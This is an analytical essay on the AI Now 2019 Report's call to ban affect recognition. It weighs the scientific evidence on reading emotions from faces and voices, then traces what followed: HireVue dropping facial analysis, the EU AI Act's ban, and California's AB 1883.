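# The AI Now 2019 Report and its call to ban affect recognition

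## What was the AI Now 2019 Report, and what did it ask for?

The *AI Now 2019 Report*, by Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019), is a 100-page survey of the social effects of artificial intelligence. The AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, published it on 12 December 2019. The report has sixteen authors and makes twelve recommendations, the first of which is that regulators ban the use of affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives. Affect recognition is software that claims to detect emotion, personality or other inner states from the face, voice, gait or other bodily signals. A company might use it to score how keen a job applicant looks in a video interview, or a hospital might use it to judge how much pain a patient is in.

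For the report, Crawford and colleagues reviewed a year of research, journalism and campaigns and based policy demands on them. They ran no new experiments, so the report's factual claims are about as reliable as the studies and news stories behind them.

### The institute and its annual reports

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute in 2017. Crawford was then a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led Google's Open Research Group, according to *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, an article from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. Six NYU schools supported the institute, including law, business and engineering. It studied how AI affects people's rights, work and safety, and worked with the American Civil Liberties Union to find out which communities the technology affected most.

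Whittaker left Google in 2019. By then, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019), she and her colleagues had been organizing against harmful uses of AI and workplace abuses. At least one of the report's authors had therefore taken part in the movement it describes, which is worth remembering where its account of that movement is flattering.

The AI Now Institute has been independent since mid-2022 and takes no corporate money. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the 2019 report, now direct it. Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, according to Berliner Festspiele's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026). Crawford is a professor at the University of Southern California and still a researcher at Microsoft, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kate Crawford*.

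The 2019 report was the fourth in a yearly series that began in 2016, before the institute had formally opened. When the AI Now Institute (2017) announced the second report, it called on core public institutions, such as courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and schools, to immediately stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. The institute was therefore already demanding a halt before 2019, though in 2017 it allowed agencies to keep using software that had gone through validation, auditing or public review.

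A year later Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, asked who is responsible when an AI system harms someone, and how to put the harm right. They described an "accountability gap" between the people who build and profit from AI and the people who bear the consequences. Their remedies assumed that most of these systems would stay in use, and mostly aimed to make someone answerable for them. Agencies that already oversee a sector, such as health or education, would get powers to audit the AI in it. Companies selling to government would waive trade secrecy, consumer protection agencies would apply truth-in-advertising law to AI products, and technology companies would protect whistleblowers and employees who refused work on grounds of conscience.

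The executive summary of the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) starts from the same accountability gap, then turns to people who wanted particular systems stopped. The institute called this "pushback", meaning organized resistance to AI systems by communities, workers, students, researchers and lawmakers. This was a change of emphasis, since Whittaker and colleagues had already written about an emerging coalition of researchers and organizers in 2018, and had asked for more money for litigation and labour organizing. The 2019 report also addressed more of its demands to the state, with six of its twelve recommendations for governments or their agencies to act on, compared with three of ten in 2018.

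### The October symposium and the thesis

Much of the report's material first appeared at the institute's fourth annual symposium, "The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI", held at NYU on 2 October 2019. Most of the speakers on its four panels were involved in ongoing disputes. One panel covered AI in policing and border control. Another included Brooklyn tenants who were opposing their landlord's plan for a facial recognition entry system. A third featured Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who had sued the state of Michigan over software that wrongly accused benefit claimants of fraud. The fourth covered organizing among Amazon warehouse workers and app-based drivers.

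Crawford and Whittaker opened the evening with a talk on five themes:

- facial and affect recognition;
- a move in research from correcting "AI bias" to seeking justice;
- surveillance in cities and at borders;
- labour and worker organizing;
- AI's climate impact.

All five reappear among the recommendations two months later. Two of the report's co-authors, Varoon Mathur and Genevieve Fried, also made a visual timeline of the year's campaigns, laws and publications, which the AI Now Institute said was not exhaustive.

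The AI Now 2019 Report ties these themes together with the thesis that AI widens inequality by giving more information and control to those who already have power. For example, when warehouse software sets each worker's target and logs their pace, the employer gains a minute-by-minute record and grounds for discipline, while the worker gets neither the data nor a say in the target. The institute saw the same pattern where welfare agencies let algorithms decide on benefits and where immigration authorities track migrants.

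If that is right, better engineering will not solve the problem. The founders argued in October that even a perfectly accurate facial recognition system would do unequal harm, because the police already watch and arrest some groups more than others. In an article in *Nature*, Crawford called such systems "dangerous when they fail, and harmful when they work." The same view also explains why a report about AI covers unions, pay and whistleblowers at such length.

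The report's support for this thesis has a weakness, though. The thesis is about AI in general, but the report surveys cases that provoked pushback, so it would seldom include systems that helped people or that nobody minded. The cases can show that AI has strengthened the powerful in a number of places, but not how common that is.

The AI Now Institute also argued that community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, not corporate ethics statements, had been mainly responsible for restraining the industry so far. It said governments were adopting AI for surveillance faster than they were regulating it.

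### Work, climate, research and health

Recommendations 3, 6 and 7 are about labour and the industry itself. The sixth concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to set workers' tasks, pace, pay or discipline. Alexandra Mateescu and Aiha Nguyen, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, list its usual features: extensive data collection on workers, decisions that respond to the data in real time, full or partial automation of those decisions, ratings and metrics in place of a manager's evaluation, and "nudges" and penalties to steer behaviour. The institute's examples were Amazon warehouses, Uber and Instacart. It blamed such systems for productivity targets that injure people and for unpredictable pay cuts, and it wanted workers to have the right to contest these decisions and to agree on standards collectively. It also wanted companies to let workers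 organize without retaliation.

In recommendation 7, the institute wanted companies to let the people who write software trace where their work goes, who uses it and for what, so that they can object before it is too late. An engineer who trains a model to recognize objects from the air may not know whether the customer wants it for disaster relief or for choosing targets, because sales departments and executives decide that under confidential contracts. In recommendation 3, the institute asked the industry to publish more about pay, hiring and its handling of harassment complaints, and to end unequal pay. It wanted these reforms to cover the temporary and contract workers, many of them people of color, who do much of the industry's work on worse terms.

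In recommendation 5, the institute asked governments to make large AI providers publicly disclose the climate impact of AI development, much as they do for car makers and airlines. Providers would have to report their impact separately from any offsets they had bought, so that a company could not use offsets to reduce its reported figure to zero. They would also have to tell developers and researchers the specific climate impact of their own use of the provider's infrastructure. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues had treated energy use as one item in a full account of an AI system's supply chain. The 2019 report gave it a separate recommendation and called for a legal duty to disclose it.

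Recommendation 10 extends algorithmic impact assessments, which the institute had promoted in an earlier report. In these assessments, an agency or company works out the likely social effects of an AI system and decides whether and how to use it. They already covered bias, discrimination and due process, and the institute wanted them to cover climate, health and geographical displacement as well.

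Two recommendations are for researchers. In the fourth, the institute argued that work on AI bias should go beyond technical fixes aimed at statistical parity, which a system meets when it selects members of different groups at equal rates. Parity might not be enough for affect recognition, because software could assign personality types at the same rates in every group and still be wrong about everyone. The institute wanted researchers to examine the categories themselves, and to draw on fields that have long done so, such as disability studies and critical race studies. In the eleventh, it said that machine learning researchers should assess the risks of their work and document where their models and data come from, and it pointed to two existing templates, Model Cards for models and Datasheets for datasets.

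The twelfth and last recommendation is that lawmakers require informed consent for any use of personal data in health-related AI. Doctors normally explain a study's risks to patients, get their agreement before enrolling them and let them withdraw, whereas engineers who build training sets often scrape publicly available data without telling the people in it.

### Biometrics: a moratorium and a ban

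The remaining four recommendations (1, 2, 8 and 9) deal mainly with biometric data, meaning data about the body, from DNA to an image of a face. Recommendation 8 builds on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed over a decade earlier, which lets individuals sue private companies for almost any unauthorized collection or use of such data. The AI Now Institute urged other states to adopt the law and extend it to government, which the Illinois version doesn't cover. Recommendation 9 addresses overlaps between private and public surveillance, for example when police forces work with Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras, or when governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America build biometric identity schemes that companies can also use. The institute asked for oversight of these arrangements, and for public disclosure and debate of the contracts.

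The report's two central demands are easy to confuse because both concern software that analyzes faces. One is a moratorium on facial recognition, which identifies or verifies a person from an image of the face. The institute wanted government and business to stop using it in "sensitive social and political contexts", including surveillance, policing, education and employment, until researchers have fully studied the risks and adequate regulations exist. In the meantime, it wanted lawmakers to require enough transparency for outsiders to assess the technology, and to give affected communities the power to evaluate it for themselves and reject it.

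The report called for a ban on affect recognition with no end date. It urged regulators to "ban the use of affect recognition in important decisions" about people's lives and opportunities. Its examples were who gets an interview or a job, the price of insurance, the assessment of patients' pain, and student performance in school. If an employer filmed job interviews, software that checked an applicant's face against an identity card would fall under the moratorium and might be allowed again once there were rules for it, while software that rated the applicant's enthusiasm would be permanently banned.

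The proposed ban covers only certain uses of affect recognition, so a video game that responded to a player's smile would presumably stay legal. But the next sentence, "Until then, AI companies should stop deploying it", has no such limit. Read literally, it means companies should stop even the uses that the ban would allow. Because the institute also called affect recognition a subclass of facial recognition, the moratorium in recommendation 2 would at least cover police use of software that reads emotions from faces, which is not among the examples in recommendation 1. The label doesn't fit software that infers mood from a voice, though, so a lawmaker drafting a statute would have to decide whether to include it.

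A year earlier, Whittaker and colleagues had made a milder demand for "stringent regulation" of both facial and affect recognition. They wanted national laws with strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency, and a right for communities to refuse both technologies. They said affect recognition deserved particular attention and compared it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from physical appearance. Crawford's examples in The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018) included Faception, a company that claimed to detect terrorists from their faces, and HireVue, which recorded job applicants to predict who would make a good employee. Crawford also asked how a person profiled by such a system could ever contest the result. In 2019 the institute cited its earlier call for regulation and said that governments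 should now "specifically prohibit" affect recognition in high-stakes decisions.

The language about the science did not harden along with the demands. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues had called affect recognition "debunked pseudoscience". In recommendation 1 of the 2019 report, the AI Now Institute referred to its "contested scientific foundations", though the executive summary said the technique "has no sound scientific basis". These claims support a ban to different degrees. "Contested" is enough for a lawmaker who thinks a seller must prove a test works before anyone uses it to decide who gets a job. A lawmaker who puts the burden of proof on the critics could reply that a contested technology needs more study first, which is how the institute itself proposed to treat facial recognition.

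## Does the evidence support a ban on affect recognition?

Affect recognition software that works from video usually finds a face, codes its movements, turns those movements into scores for emotions such as anger or happiness, and passes the scores to someone who uses them to judge the person. For example, if an applicant lowers her brow while she thinks about a question in a recorded interview, the software might raise her score for anger, and a recruiter might conclude that she would be hard to work with. Some systems skip the coding and learn to label whole faces from photographs that people have labelled, but they also rely on a link between facial expressions and emotions.

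Both the coding and the labels draw heavily on the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In 1978 he and his colleague Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible movement of the face, such as 4 for a lowered brow and 12 for raised lip corners. The system only describes movements. Their emotional meanings come from Ekman's theory of basic emotions, which holds that people everywhere share a small set of emotions, each with a typical expression. For example, a lowered brow, wide eyes and tight lips together would mean anger. Many emotion-reading products are based on this theory, according to The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*.

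Critics mostly accept that software can find faces and code their movements, at least in good conditions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs agree with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures. When 38 algorithms coded less controlled images in a 2017 contest, accuracy fell below 83%. Better engineering could close that gap. Critics object mainly to inferring emotion from facial movements, because software that coded every movement perfectly would still have to guess what the movements meant.

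### How often faces match feelings

The review by Barrett and colleagues is the strongest scientific evidence that Crawford and colleagues cite. Its five authors come from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. Two of them, Adolphs and Pollak, had earlier published research that took the standard expressions for granted, and in the review they call that work flawed. The review covers more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, though its central numbers come from a much smaller set of studies.

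Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring anger from a scowl. Angry people must scowl often (reliability), and people who are not angry must rarely scowl (specificity). Both patterns must hold across studies, settings and cultures (generalizability). There must also be evidence other than the face that the person is angry (validity).

They cite a meta-analysis of reliability by Duran and Fernández-Dols, which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. Researchers in this field typically show people something likely to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, and record their faces. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett and colleagues classify 20% to 39% as weak evidence and 70% or more as strong. Most of the expected expressions appeared more often than chance would predict, so faces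 carry some information, but people usually felt an emotion without showing the expected expression.

Results from outside the laboratory look similar. In two field studies of judo fighters, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, the kind with crinkled eyes that psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. In another study, researchers filmed families at home for four days. Children scowled only 16.2% of the time in situations the researchers classed as anger.

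Researchers know much less about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people scowl when they are not angry. Anyone who wants to use a scowl as evidence of anger needs that number.

Suppose software analyzes 1,000 moments from job interviews. The applicants are angry in 100 of them, and when they are not angry they scowl 5% of the time, perhaps because they are concentrating or confused. Both figures are hypothetical. This example uses the 22% average from the meta-analysis as the rate of scowling in anger, although the rate for anger alone may differ. The applicants would then scowl in 22 of the angry moments and 45 of the other 900. Software that treated every scowl as anger would be right about only 22 of the 67 scowls, or about 33%, and would miss 78 of the 100 angry moments.

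The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people who are not angry scowl only 1% of the time, 71% of scowls mean anger. If they scowl 10% of the time, only 20% do. People in job interviews are probably angry less than 10% of the time. If they are angry 2% of the time and the other figures keep their original values, only 8% of scowls mean anger. All these calculations assume that the software never mistakes another movement for a scowl.

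Still, in the original example a scowl raises the chance of anger from 10% to 33%. A signal that weak might be good enough for an advertiser comparing thousands of viewers' reactions to two films, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but they don't cancel out for an applicant who has one interview.

### Errors that differ by race

Averaging also fails when the errors fall more heavily on one group. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) looked for such a pattern by running 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players suited the test because they were similar in age, gender, clothing and athleticism, and they looked at the camera.

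*Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue's article in The Conversation, reports that, on average, Face++ scored Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, almost identical smile scores (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100), but it rated Collison's expression 27% angry and Hayward's 0.13% angry.

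Crawford and colleagues reported that both services showed this bias no matter how much the players smiled. That matches Rhue's wording in The Conversation, but the abstract of Rhue's paper supports it only for Face++, which rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue controlled for their smiles. The gap in Microsoft's contempt scores disappeared as the smiles widened.

Nobody recorded what the players were feeling, so the test can't show how accurate either service was. The test is good evidence that both treated ambiguous faces differently by race, which should worry any employer who relies on such scores. But a vendor might be able to correct the difference with better training data, so the finding alone doesn't support a permanent ban.

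### From emotions to intentions and character

Even a correct emotion label may be poor evidence about a person. Jonathan Gratch, an affective computing researcher at the University of Southern California, led two studies in which emotion-reading algorithms failed basic tests as truth detectors. He told Neuroscience News, in *Can AI spot liars?*, that both people and algorithms rely on "a folk wisdom that our emotions are written on our face". Crawford and colleagues cited his call to pause use of the technology, which is a weaker demand than an indefinite ban.

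They also cited research from Berkeley on the importance of context. *Context Reconsidered*, by Barrett, illustrates the same point with a close-up of a woman's face that readers tend to misjudge. The full photograph shows Serena Williams in triumph, just after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a study of photographs of actors by Barrett's group. The actors used a variety of faces to portray the same emotion, and similar faces to portray different ones. Actors choose their expressions, so the study provides little evidence about involuntary ones. But if each emotion had a single recognizable face, actors would have good reason to use it.

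The AI Now Institute's definition of affect recognition also includes software that claims to detect personality, which Barrett and colleagues did not test. To support that claim, a vendor would need separate evidence that a passing expression reveals a lasting trait. Their findings make such a link hard to believe, but a lawmaker who wants to ban personality scoring shouldn't cite their paper as direct evidence.

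### The case for universal expressions

Psychologists who defend the theory of basic emotions have evidence too. In 1971 Ekman and Friesen reported that members of the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea, could match short stories about emotions to the expected photographs. Ekman also videotaped Fore participants posing emotions and showed the tapes of nine of them to 34 American students. The students identified happiness 73% of the time and anger 51% of the time, but did no better than chance on surprise and fear. In more recent studies, students from countries including China, India, Gabon and the United States posed anger, fear and surprise in broadly the expected ways.

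Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a reply to an earlier newspaper article by Barrett. He and his co-author objected that Barrett was taking a scientific dispute to the public instead of settling it in journals, and said that readers should know about the broader research on expression that Darwin inspired.

Barrett and colleagues answer that much of the support comes from how researchers designed their experiments. Many participants had to choose from a short list of emotions. When researchers offer other options, people often call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Posed expressions are also a problem because they show what people believe an angry face looks like, and spontaneous faces match those beliefs much less well. Studies in small, remote societies have also become less favourable to the theory. Barrett and colleagues judge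 that, of ten such experiments since 2008, two gave weak support and eight gave none. Trobriand Islanders, for instance, saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear.

Barrett is a long-standing critic of basic-emotion theory, and its defenders might judge the same experiments more favorably. But this dispute has limited bearing on the ban, because defenders explain many of the missing expressions by "display rules", the social habits that lead people to hide or exaggerate their feelings. Job applicants do this throughout an interview, and pupils do it in class. So even if Ekman's theory is right, software would often misread people in the settings where the AI Now Institute wanted a ban.

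The institute's term "contested" fairly describes the theory, and its phrase "no sound scientific basis" fairly describes software claimed to identify a person's emotion from the face alone. The 2018 report's "debunked pseudoscience" goes too far, because expressions indicate emotion better than chance. Some researchers have also overstated the point. In February 2020 a team that included Aleix Martinez, one of Barrett's co-authors, presented preliminary findings at a conference and suggested that "we should never trust a person's face", according to Silicon Republic's *Claims that tech can read people's emotions is 'complete baloney', study finds* (2020).

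### Voices, bodies and context

The report's examples of affect recognition include software that uses voices, pupils and brain signals. A review of facial movements can't settle whether those methods work. The ACLU of Massachusetts says "it stands to reason" that the finding about faces extends to gait and body language, but this assumes what the group needs to show.

The evidence differs from one signal to another. Gratch points out in *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* that commercial tools often assume skin conductance or heart rate reveals a person's emotional state. Barrett and colleagues briefly discuss such measurements, and the results are no better than those for faces. When people are angry, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Brain-imaging studies have found patterns that seem to distinguish emotions, but the patterns change from study to study.

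Voices may be more promising than faces. In the study of families at home, children raised their voices 42% of the time in anger situations, more than twice as often as they scowled. This doesn't prove that software can detect anger in voices, because children also shout when they are excited. But it gives lawmakers a reason to look at the evidence about voices before treating voice software like face software.

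Barrett and colleagues also think combining weak signals might work where each one fails alone. They propose recording people's faces, posture, voices, gaze, heart activity and surroundings across many situations, and learning each person's patterns separately. Barrett told the Daily Herald that the tools to learn what expressions mean in context already existed, but companies were using them to ask the wrong questions. Today's multimodal AI models can process video, sound and words together, so they can use much of the context that face-reading software ignored. A 2019 review of evidence about faces alone therefore can't establish that these models fail.

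To test such a model, though, researchers need to know what a person really feels. No physical measurement identifies an emotion, so they use the person's own account or the judgment of observers. Both can be wrong, and observers may also agree with each other for the wrong reasons. Gratch observed in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Amazon's A.I. Emotion-Recognition Software Confuses Expressions for Feelings* (2019) that people consistently rate a smiling image as happy. A model that matched their ratings every time would have learned how a face looks to others, but might still be wrong about what the person feels.

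### A ban, or a duty to prove validity?

If the only objection to affect recognition is that it doesn't work, better tools could remove that objection. Barrett and colleagues call it "premature to use this technology to reach conclusions about what people feel", and then propose research. Their evidence justifies suspending the use of face-reading software in important decisions, but not a rule that would stay in force after someone had built a valid tool. The argument that the technology doesn't work supports only a moratorium on affect recognition, like the one the AI Now Institute proposed for facial recognition.

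A lawmaker could achieve this by requiring vendors to prove a product's validity before anyone uses it in an important decision. The details of the test would matter a lot because, as the history of the research shows, a vendor could get an impressive accuracy figure by using posed photographs and a short list of emotion labels. A serious test would use spontaneous behaviour in the setting where the customer plans to use the product. It would report false alarms as well as correct detections, separately for each racial group, and compare the results with something other than observers' opinions of the same faces.

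Software that relied on the face alone would almost certainly fail that test, so the duty would at first have much the same effect as a ban. A ban would be simpler to enforce, so a regulator without the expertise to judge vendors' studies might prefer it. But that reason for a ban depends on the regulator's abilities, not on the scientific evidence.

Vendors could also avoid claiming that their products detect emotion. An employer might find that a score from video interviews predicted job performance, regardless of what the score measured. If that result held up in independent tests and for every group, the objection about validity would be much weaker in hiring, and supporters of a ban would need a different argument.

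### If the software worked

The AI Now Institute's 2018 report compared affect recognition to physiognomy and, as Biometric Update's *AI Now Institute calls for regulation of facial recognition* noted, to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. The comparison is partly about accuracy, since physiognomists were wrong about people. It also concerns ranking people by their bodies, which gives them little chance to explain themselves and lets the person doing the ranking present a prejudice as a measurement.

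The institute argues more broadly that AI strengthens those who already have power, a problem that more accurate affect recognition would make worse. If software really could detect workers' feelings, a manager could learn who resented a new schedule, or who was too anxious about losing their job to ask for a raise, while the workers would learn nothing about the manager. People can usually decide what to say at work, but they have less control over their faces and almost none over their pulse. According to the Conversation article, Black people may also need to exaggerate their smiles to get fair scores, so the software would make interviews more work for them.

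This makes the validity problem harder to solve with better technology. The improvements Barrett and colleagues suggest depend on recording much more about each person, in more places and over a longer time. Scientists can do that with willing volunteers, but an employer would have to expand surveillance of staff to gain the accuracy.

One objection to the power argument is that people already judge each other by their faces. Barrett and colleagues cite research showing that defendants who look untrustworthy receive harsher sentences, and a ban on software would not change that. Software is also easier to audit than people are. Rhue, for example, ran the same 400 portraits through two services and compared the scores. But unlike a biased interviewer, who affects the applicants at one company, a biased product can reject the same person at every company that buys it.

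The argument might also justify banning too much. Accurate records of typing speed or sales give employers power too, and few people would ban all of them. Supporters of a ban have to explain why feelings deserve more protection, and why weaker remedies, such as consent or a right to contest decisions, would not be enough. Their best answer is that consent means little if people lose the job by refusing. That is plausible for most applicants, but it is a judgment about bargaining power, which studies of facial expressions can't confirm.

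The power argument is therefore strongest where the person using the software has interests opposed to those of the person it analyzes, as employers and insurers do. An insurer, for example, could use signs of anxiety to raise someone's premium. In pain assessment, a patient who can't speak would benefit from an accurate reading, and the nurse usually wants the same thing as the patient, although a hospital could also use a low score to refuse painkillers. A rule based closely on these arguments would ban affect recognition in hiring and insurance but allow it in pain assessment once someone had proved that it worked, whereas Recommendation 1 would ban it in all three.

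## How was the call for a ban received, and what became of it?

Reuters, the BBC and MIT Technology Review all led their December 2019 coverage of the report with the call for a ban. The coverage was sympathetic. Jee (2019), in MIT Technology Review, reported the institute's demand alongside the review by Barrett and colleagues, and The Next Web's *AI Now 2019 report slams government use of facial recognition, biased AI* (2019) called the report "exactly as dismaying as we thought it would be".

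Reporters also asked the companies named in the report to respond, and most of the answers avoided the question of whether the software works. HireVue told Reuters, whose story NDTV carried, that it had not seen the report. Its spokeswoman said the technology had helped many candidates by removing human bias from hiring. That claim doesn't show that a candidate's face predicts anything about the job. Amazon said its Rekognition software only judges how a face looks and doesn't claim to show what the person feels. That comes close to conceding the institute's scientific point, although a customer who sees a score for anger may miss the distinction. Microsoft did not comment.

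The BBC's *Emotion-detecting tech should be restricted by law* has replies from three more companies. Lee Reiber of Oxygen Forensics, which offered emotion detection to police, said that detecting anger, stress or anxiety gives investigators "additional insight", assuming that his software could detect them. Joshua Feast, chief executive of the voice-analysis company Cogito, was more cautious, saying the industry needed more proof before emotion detection could make automated decisions. For now, he said, software should flag behaviour that stands in for an emotion and leave the judgment to a person.

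Charles Nduka, whose company Emteq was building emotion sensing into virtual-reality headsets, came closest to the institute's position. He agreed that software can't identify an emotion from a face without knowing the context, and he supported regulation. But he worried that a clumsy law would also stop medical work. He had some reason to worry, because although Recommendation 1 would not have restricted research, it lists pain assessment among the uses to ban.

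### Researchers and critics

Two months later, *Emotion AI researchers say overblown claims give their work a bad name*, by Chen and Hao, described similar unease among scientists who work on the technology. Elisabeth André of the University of Augsburg told the two writers that no serious researcher would claim to know what people think from their facial movements, according to *Emotion AI Researchers Question Accuracy, Call For Regulation* (Curry, 2020). Nuria Oliver, a data scientist, preferred certification to a ban. She wanted a process for technology similar to the one regulators already use to check that food and medicines are safe and do what their makers claim.

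Whittaker said that research should continue and that the institute objected to "unregulated, unvalidated, scientifically unfounded" commercial products. By that wording, a product that passed a test like Oliver's might be acceptable, but recommendation 1 makes no such exception.

The field also began to discuss misuse more openly. Partnership on AI's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* reports that the field's main conference added its first panel on the subject. It also cites American and British surveys in which almost everyone objected to some current uses in advertising and hiring. Even Ekman, whose theory underlies many of the products, wants heavy regulation, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*.

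In *Is Mona Lisa Happy?*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, made a fuller case against bans in 2023, when the European Parliament was proposing one. He accuses critics of contradicting themselves when they say that the software can't detect emotions and that it invades privacy, since he thinks it would have to work to invade anyone's privacy. He also argues that they overlook its benefits, for example to blind people and to the roughly 10% of the population who have trouble identifying emotions. Instead of a ban, he wants government laboratories to test the products or hold open competitions.

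The charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a camera that records a worker's face all day is intrusive even if the software misreads every expression, and a wrong label can still lead to someone losing a job. But Castro has a point about campaigners who describe the same product as mind-reading and as snake oil. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024), which supports more regulation, also warns advocates against "criti-hype", criticism that repeats vendors' inflated claims about their products. Recommendation 1 would still allow beneficial uses such as software that tells a blind person how a friend looks, because that software would make no important decision about anyone.

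Other organizations proposed bans of different scope. According to Sharma, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wanted to outlaw emotion detection altogether. The Brookings Institution proposed a ban only in federal law enforcement, because it thought some other uses might prove valuable and deserved more research.

### HireVue gives up reading faces

Pressure on HireVue started before the AI Now report came out. On 6 November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. EPIC (2019) charged that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition and that it judged applicants with an opaque algorithm. According to Bloomberg Law, EPIC also argued that candidates can't consent to an analysis nobody explains to them.

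HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The company's chief data scientist gave a technical reason in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), writing that software had become so much better at analyzing what candidates said that visual data no longer added significant predictive power.

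She told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, said this wasn't worth having given people's concerns about bias. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the change came a year after its complaint and that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry.

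The two explanations fit together, since a company will more readily give up an unpopular feature if it does little. But Parker spoke of public concern about "everything related to AI" and didn't single out any critic, so we can't tell from his account how much AI Now contributed.

HireVue's figures also bear on whether an employer could ignore emotions and use faces only to predict job performance. The company had a commercial reason to find that faces helped, but it found that they added almost nothing. However, the figures are HireVue's own, and they measure only what faces add to a candidate's words. Zuloaga told SHRM that faces and words often align closely, so a face might predict a little on its own without adding to what the words already predict.

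HireVue continued to analyze speech. Parker said the company mainly assessed the content of a transcript, but Zuloaga said pauses and tone were still small factors in the model and the company was checking them for bias. Because AI Now's definition of affect recognition includes voices, HireVue had met only part of the demand. The decision also did not bind other vendors, though Zuloaga hoped it would become an industry standard.

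### From disclosure to prohibition in Europe

Illinois had already passed its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act when the AI Now report appeared, and the act took effect in January 2020. Curry writes that the act made AI analysis of job interviews illegal, but SHRM describes it as requiring candidates' consent. HireVue supported the act, which is much weaker than a ban.

Whittaker made the institute's case to a House committee in January 2020, saying that affect recognition lacked scientific consensus and resembled discredited pseudoscience. Sharma found only one substantive discussion of the subject in Congress between that hearing and 2024. Senator Ron Wyden called the technology "bunk science" in 2023, but no federal ban followed.

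The European Union went much further. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, only required users of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a legal analysis, judged this insufficient and cited Barrett and colleagues on the weakness of the science. A large coalition of civil society groups then campaigned for a ban, arguing that the technology was pseudoscientific.

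In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, work and education. *EU law and emotion data* (2023) quotes the Parliament's broad definition of emotion recognition, which covered inferences about "emotions, thoughts, states of mind or intentions" from data about a person's body or behaviour.

Article 5(1)(f) of the final act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans the technology only in workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. EPIC (2024), in comments to the Dutch data protection authority, describes the ban as covering systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. It would therefore apply to an employer who used software to infer a worker's mood from a recorded voice, but not from the wording of emails.

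Sharma credits the European coalition with the change from disclosure to prohibition, and blames political compromise for the ban's narrower final scope. The coalition used the same scientific argument as AI Now, which is evidence that the two agreed but not that AI Now influenced the coalition.

### California's AB 1883

California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. State Assembly member Isaac Bryan wrote the bill, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. It passed the Senate 29 to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026), and the Assembly agreed to the final version 56 to 8. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

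The central rule in the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, bars employers from using a workplace surveillance tool "that uses artificial intelligence on employees" to recognize, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Neural data means measurements of nervous system activity, such as brainwaves. The rule applies to private companies and to state and local government.

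Under AB 1883, a surveillance tool can be anything that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour other than by a person watching them directly. It doesn't have to use biometric data. Software that inferred frustration from a worker's chat messages would therefore be illegal in California, although the European ban would not cover it. But AB 1883 covers only emotional states, so it would not prohibit software that claimed to read an employee's personality.

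The act's largest omission is job applicants. It defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer" and never mentions applicants, so it probably doesn't cover the video interviews that made HireVue notorious. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) preserves, included independent contractors, but legislators removed them, along with limits on facial recognition and on inferences from a worker's gait. One draft would have banned any tool "capable of" recognizing emotions. The enacted version bans using a tool for that purpose, so an employer can keep a general-purpose AI model that could infer emotions, as long as nobody uses it to do so.

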